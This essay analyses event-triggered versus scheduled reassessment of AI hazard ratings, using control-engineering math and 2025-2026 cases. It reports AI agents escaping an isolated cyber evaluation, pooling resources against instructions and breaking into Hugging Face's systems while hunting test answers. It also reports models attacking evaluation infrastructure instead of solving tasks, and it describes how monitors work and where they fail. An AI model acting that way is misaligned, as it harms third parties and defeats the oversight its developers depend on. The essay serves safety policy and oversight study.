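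False alarms may do more damage by making reviewers careless. In this example, about one report in nine is genuine. If committee members get used to dismissing reports and wrongly dismiss a third of the genuine ones, the share caught falls from 60 to 40 percent and the mean lag rises from 7.2 to 10.8 months. Making a trigger more sensitive can therefore lengthen the lag if the additional reports are mostly false alarms.

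An AI developer can tolerate fewer false alarms if each one triggers a comprehensive assessment that takes a month. Six in a year would occupy one evaluation team for half its time. A quick screening can filter out many false alarms, although it may miss real gains in capability.

### What control engineering adds

Control engineers face a similar choice when they decide when a machine should measure and correct itself. In periodic sampling, the machine measures at fixed times. In event-based sampling, it acts only when the error, its distance from a target, reaches a set limit. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) compared the two mathematically in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*.

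In the simplest case, a quantity drifts randomly from its target, with no tendency to go up or down, and a controller can return it to the target instantly. For hazard classification, the distance from the target would be the difference between the current hazard and the hazard on record, and a review would return it to zero.

Suppose the variance of the error, a measure of its expected spread, grows by s each month after a correction. If the controller acts every T months, the average squared error over the cycle is sT/2. If it instead acts whenever the error reaches a in either direction, it acts every a²/s months on average, and the average squared error is a²/6. The two controllers act equally often when a² equals sT, and the event-based controller's average squared error is then sT/6, a third of the periodic controller's. The periodic controller does worse because it makes some corrections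 when the error is still small and leaves some large errors uncorrected until the next scheduled date.

This proof depends on observing the error continuously and without effort, and nobody can observe the hazard of a virus or an AI model that way. A time horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models because its capacity is limited. A biosafety committee may not review a virus at all between renewals. Event triggers in these fields can therefore fire only when a proxy changes or a report arrives.

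Extending the calculation shows how good the proxy has to be. Suppose the error has two independent parts, one that the proxy registers continuously and one that only a full review reveals. If r is the first part's share of the variance and both designs average the same number of reviews, the average squared error with the trigger is (5 − 4r)/3 times that with a fixed schedule.

| Share of the variance that the proxy registers | Average squared error, compared with a fixed schedule |
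|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33x |
| 75% | 0.67x |
| 50% | 1.00x |
| 25% | 1.33x |
| Close to 0% | 1.67x |

On these assumptions, an event trigger outperforms a fixed schedule only if its proxy captures more than half of the variance. With a weaker proxy, the trigger performs worse because reviews are irregularly spaced, and the error that the proxy misses keeps growing during the longest gaps. A backstop interval would shorten those gaps, so this comparison understates the performance of triggered designs that include one.

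Åström and Bernhardsson also assume a quantity that is equally likely to rise or fall, whereas AI capability mostly rises. If growth were perfectly steady, a trigger would fire at regular intervals and a calendar set to the same interval would do just as well. The advantage of triggers comes from irregular growth, so they are more promising for a laboratory experiment or a new tool than for a smooth industry trend.

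In the mathematical model, a correction also takes effect immediately, whereas a new classification must first be processed. The squared error treats overestimates and underestimates of hazard as equally bad, although an underestimate leaves people working with inadequate safeguards. Finally, investigators and companies reporting on their own work have a stake in the result, unlike the sensor in an engineering model.

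## What has revealed AI capability gains between scheduled reviews?

The formulas for detection lag assume that somebody eventually notices a capability gain. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest who notices and how. OpenAI found three of the gains while preparing to release a new model or system, and a government institute measured a possible fourth. In the fifth case, a model's ability became apparent when it broke into another company's computers during a test. No calendar deadline seems to have prompted any of these discoveries.

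### Upgrades that came with a release

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its future models would carry a higher risk of helping people create biological weapons (Fortune, 2025). That month it published plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out complex tasks in many steps. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI was treating the system as High capability in biology. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution and had not shown that the system could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon.

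A written trigger clearly covered ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI's framework applies to every planned release of a frontier model. A trigger based on training compute would have been less reliable, since much of what was new about the system was its tools. The public never used the system under a lower rating, so the processing lag did no harm outside the company. The detection lag is unknown, because OpenAI's staff may have used early versions for some time before evaluators assessed them.

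The June forecast may have mattered as much as the July assessment, because some safeguards take months to build. Anthropic had made a similar upgrade shortly before, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 after classifying all its earlier models at Level 2.

OpenAI handled cyber capability in much the same way. Its November 2025 programming model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was below the High threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI expected further gains and announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Planning this way lets evaluators seriously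 consider the higher category without waiting for a surprising result.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports a dispute over which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex's new High rating required. Safety experts said in February that the rating required protections against the model deceiving its developers or working against them during heavy internal use, and that OpenAI had not put these in place. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

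On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards were required only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High cyber rating as a precaution, but would not assume autonomy until the model had demonstrated it. A model could therefore keep its cyber rating, become more autonomous through a better scaffold, and need the extra safeguards with no date set for checking. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, argued in July that the models in the Hugging Face incident clearly had long-range autonomy. His argument shows how soon the autonomy condition could matter, though not that GPT-5.3-Codex met it five months earlier.

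### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different times) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated cyberattack. The checkpoint it reported on in April 2026 completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the one it reported on in May completed it in 6 of 10.

Ten runs each cannot establish that the later checkpoint was better. Suppose the two were equally capable and nine of the twenty runs succeeded. Chance alone would then divide the successes at least as unevenly as six to three in about 37 percent of cases. Each result is also compatible with a wide range of true success rates:

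| Result | 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 percent |

If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, the institute would have needed about 42 runs of each checkpoint for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. This could be expensive, since each run is a long attack with many steps.

Even by itself, the April result proved that the model could complete the attack, because it did so three times. For a hazard classification, this often matters more than the exact success rate, at least if an attacker can try repeatedly. A small number of runs is less useful for showing that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten would fail all ten runs about 35 percent of the time, and evaluators might then wrongly conclude that it could not complete the attack.

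Nothing in Anthropic's published policy seems to have required the second test, and no reclassification followed, so there is no delay to measure. The policy no longer referred to cyber operations, so it had no cyber threshold for the result to cross. An outside evaluator can measure a gain that the developer's rules do not cover, but the developer then has to decide for itself how to respond.

### The Hugging Face incident

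In July 2026, OpenAI was running routine tests of an internal research model's cyber capability, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the model's full ability. Agents running the model escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for answers to the test. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released with a High cyber rating, also took part. OpenAI (2026) concluded that abilities the UK AI Security Institute had measured in simulations "do apply in real-world settings".

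The test score would not have revealed this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the correct answer but continued because they wrongly believed the grader required more. Their attack on another company did not improve their score. An evaluator looking only at the results would have seen a model cheating or failing on very hard tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved.

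Measuring the model's size would not have helped much either, because OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. But OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The agents were supposed to work on their tasks separately, but they pooled their discoveries and computing power. No evaluator had planned this form of elicitation, which OpenAI says amplified the agents' abilities well beyond those of any single agent.

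OpenAI had several earlier signals, which OpenAI dates in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent reach the internet without permission | The leaders who later handle the July alert do not know its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff trace the activity to a cyber evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
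| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage | OpenAI repairs the affected service and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A third alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates and begins to stop the evaluation |
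| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | It informs Hugging Face and starts containing the activity |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. Recognition took about 55 days, counted from the internal team's observation in late May. For most of that time, some people at OpenAI knew that agents were getting around their restrictions, but the people responsible for responding did not understand what this implied. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these early observations as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

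The staff who answered the first two alerts treated them mainly as computer system problems. They investigated, and made repairs after the second alert, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that either alert led anyone to reconsider how dangerous the model was. A biologist who blames an odd result on a bad batch of mice makes a similar mistake.

The written rules offered little guidance. OpenAI's framework would have applied only if somebody had recognised how capable the internal system was, and the company's promise to consider new evidence did not specify whether this kind of alert counted as evidence. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a serious incident is a reason for a new assessment, unless the model is still in development and the developer never intends to release it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's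 reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

### Had the research model crossed the Critical threshold?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that "it looks awfully like" the model met the criteria for Critical, and Johnson said that a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

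Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Johnson acknowledged that the first condition is open to dispute because it is unclear whether the flaws in this incident were severe enough. The second seems closer to what happened. OpenAI concluded in its report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and no person had directed the attack.

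One reason to hesitate is that the agents attacked as a group with a great deal of computation, while the framework describes what "the model" can do. Another is that one successful attack doesn't show that a model can succeed reliably against other targets. But a classification meant to prevent severe harm should probably count what a model achieves when many copies run together, since a developer or a thief could easily run many copies.

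OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and said a review was under way. On 28 July it promised to take the completed review to its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee under the framework. On 7 August it said it had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High rather than Critical, and in September it described another model as the first to be designated Critical. OpenAI therefore had not given the research model that rating by then, although it had not publicly argued that the model fell short of it.

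In practice, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model by 25 July and was locking away copies of its weights. These measures protected people from this model about as well as a Critical rating would have, but they did less to settle the meaning of the threshold, which other models would soon approach.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra was a different model that OpenAI was preparing for release, and OpenAI says Astra took no part in exploiting Hugging Face. On 19 July, however, agents running a model from the same family as Astra, but with different later training, regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. The abilities of a related model are imperfect evidence about Astra, but they would have been a good reason to test it soon.

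OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

The final classification therefore came 25 days after the announcement. OpenAI seems to have spent at least part of that time making better tests. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some answers in training. OpenAI built a new set from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than Sol. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

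OpenAI began applying stricter controls to Astra on 7 August, before it reached a final judgement, so how quickly it finished the assessment mattered very little. HHS's listing of chimeric coronaviruses also put safeguards in place before the final judgement. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the processing lag would have meant at least 25 days of work under the weaker safeguards.

A written trigger covered Astra because OpenAI planned to release it. The research model had no planned release, and OpenAI had no comparable occasion to decide its category publicly. That may partly explain the difference in outcome, as may the scrutiny that followed the incident.

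### Can continuous monitoring serve as a trigger?

Monitoring shows what a model does outside the tasks that evaluators set in periodic tests. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitors for misaligned behaviour on internal use and on the training runs it considered riskiest. They were not active in the cyber evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an account of OpenAI's 29 October post.

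OpenAI has since extended the system. Lightweight detectors first scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. If they find one, a second AI model reads the recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then reconstruct the whole episode, and for sensitive work the system also checks network records before determining whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses little computation on the first step because it covers so much activity, and more on the few cases that remain.

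Business Today reports that OpenAI tested the new system by replaying July's recorded activity through it. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it believed the alert would have given its staff time to intervene "well before" the models could reach external services.

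OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent check of it. In August the company said it had used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the October system inherited those improvements, its success on the same incident is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one. The replay also cannot show how people would have responded. On 27 June, OpenAI staff received an alert and traced it to the right evaluation, but they let the evaluation continue.

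Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Detection was far quicker than periodic testing would allow, since even weekly tests would have an average lag of three and a half days.

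Besides being fast, monitoring may catch a model doing something that evaluators did not think to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

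But a monitor cannot detect an ability that a model never uses. After the July incident, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and recorded whether they tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried in 56 percent of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never tried. Monitoring these tests would have produced many alerts about Sol and none about Astra, although only Astra had Critical capability. Ordinary capability tests revealed Astra's ability before the model had done anything wrong.

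Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can judge the model from its written reasoning. If that trend continues, monitors that depend on this reasoning will become less sensitive as models become more dangerous.

False alarms also limit the system. OpenAI lets alerts wake staff only for frontier training. Staff handle most other alerts during working hours, and the company has switched off notifications for internal use of its programming tool, Codex. It is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause a model's activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

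Coverage is weakest for released models, even though outside users are most likely to discover a better tool or prompt. A version of the system monitors customers' use of tools with models above the Critical cyber threshold. It can pause a conversation but does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers, so OpenAI could stop a dangerous session without anyone at the company learning that its model had become more capable.

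Even inside the company, an alert first leads to a security response, in which staff decide whether to stop the activity. No published rule requires them to reopen the model's classification afterwards. For abilities that a model uses, continuous monitoring gives a faster signal than periodic testing, but it is a poor replacement for tests of abilities the model has not used.

### Gains that nobody noticed

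All five cases are known because somebody noticed something and made it public. Since they exclude undetected gains, they cannot be used to estimate the miss rate, which is the share of gains that evaluators fail to detect. Five known cases are consistent with a total of six gains and a miss rate of 17 percent, or a total of fifty and a miss rate of 90 percent.

Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that other major incidents of this kind may still be unknown, because OpenAI apparently learned of its models' actions only after the victim had spoken publicly. Two discoveries soon gave this argument some support. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's review also found that its models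 had accessed a few accounts on other services in unrelated tests.

The sample is also skewed toward OpenAI, which accounts for four of the five cases and has published a great deal about them. This does not show that its models gain dangerous abilities more often than those of companies that publish less. Three of the gains were found before a release because that is when companies test most thoroughly. None of the five is a clear case of a model becoming more dangerous after release through better elicitation. Such gains may be rare, or developers may seldom retest models that customers already use.

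A developer can estimate part of its miss rate by checking a random sample of what its usual detectors ignore. OpenAI sends 5 percent of the activity that its first detectors do not flag to the second stage of monitoring. If this sample contained four real problems, the estimate for all unflagged activity would be about 80, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 200. The estimate leaves out anything that the second stage also misses and anything outside the monitoring system. Researchers who tested an earlier version of the system for METR estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of OpenAI's internal agent activity with its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

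Nobody knows when any of these models acquired the ability in question, so the times in the table run from the first public or recorded sign of it. The full lags were probably longer.

| Case | Previous assessment | What revealed the gain | Did a written trigger cover it? | Time to reclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's earlier models were approaching High in biology | Assessment before release | Yes, a planned release | Rated High at launch, about a month after OpenAI's public warning |
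| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Earlier models were below High in cybersecurity | Assessment before release | Yes, a planned release | Treated as High from launch, with a dispute over safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April–May 2026 | An earlier checkpoint completed 3 of 10 runs | An outside test, in which a later checkpoint completed 6 of 10; the difference may be chance | Apparently not | None, as Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold |
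| OpenAI's internal research model, July 2026 | No published rating | The model's conduct during a cyber evaluation | Only in general terms, as new evidence or a much more capable internal system | No published reclassification; about 55 days from the first sign to recognition of the breach |
| Astra, August–September 2026 | The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High | Internal tests and expert assessments before release | Yes, a planned release | 25 days from "cannot rule out" to Critical, with stricter controls from the first day |
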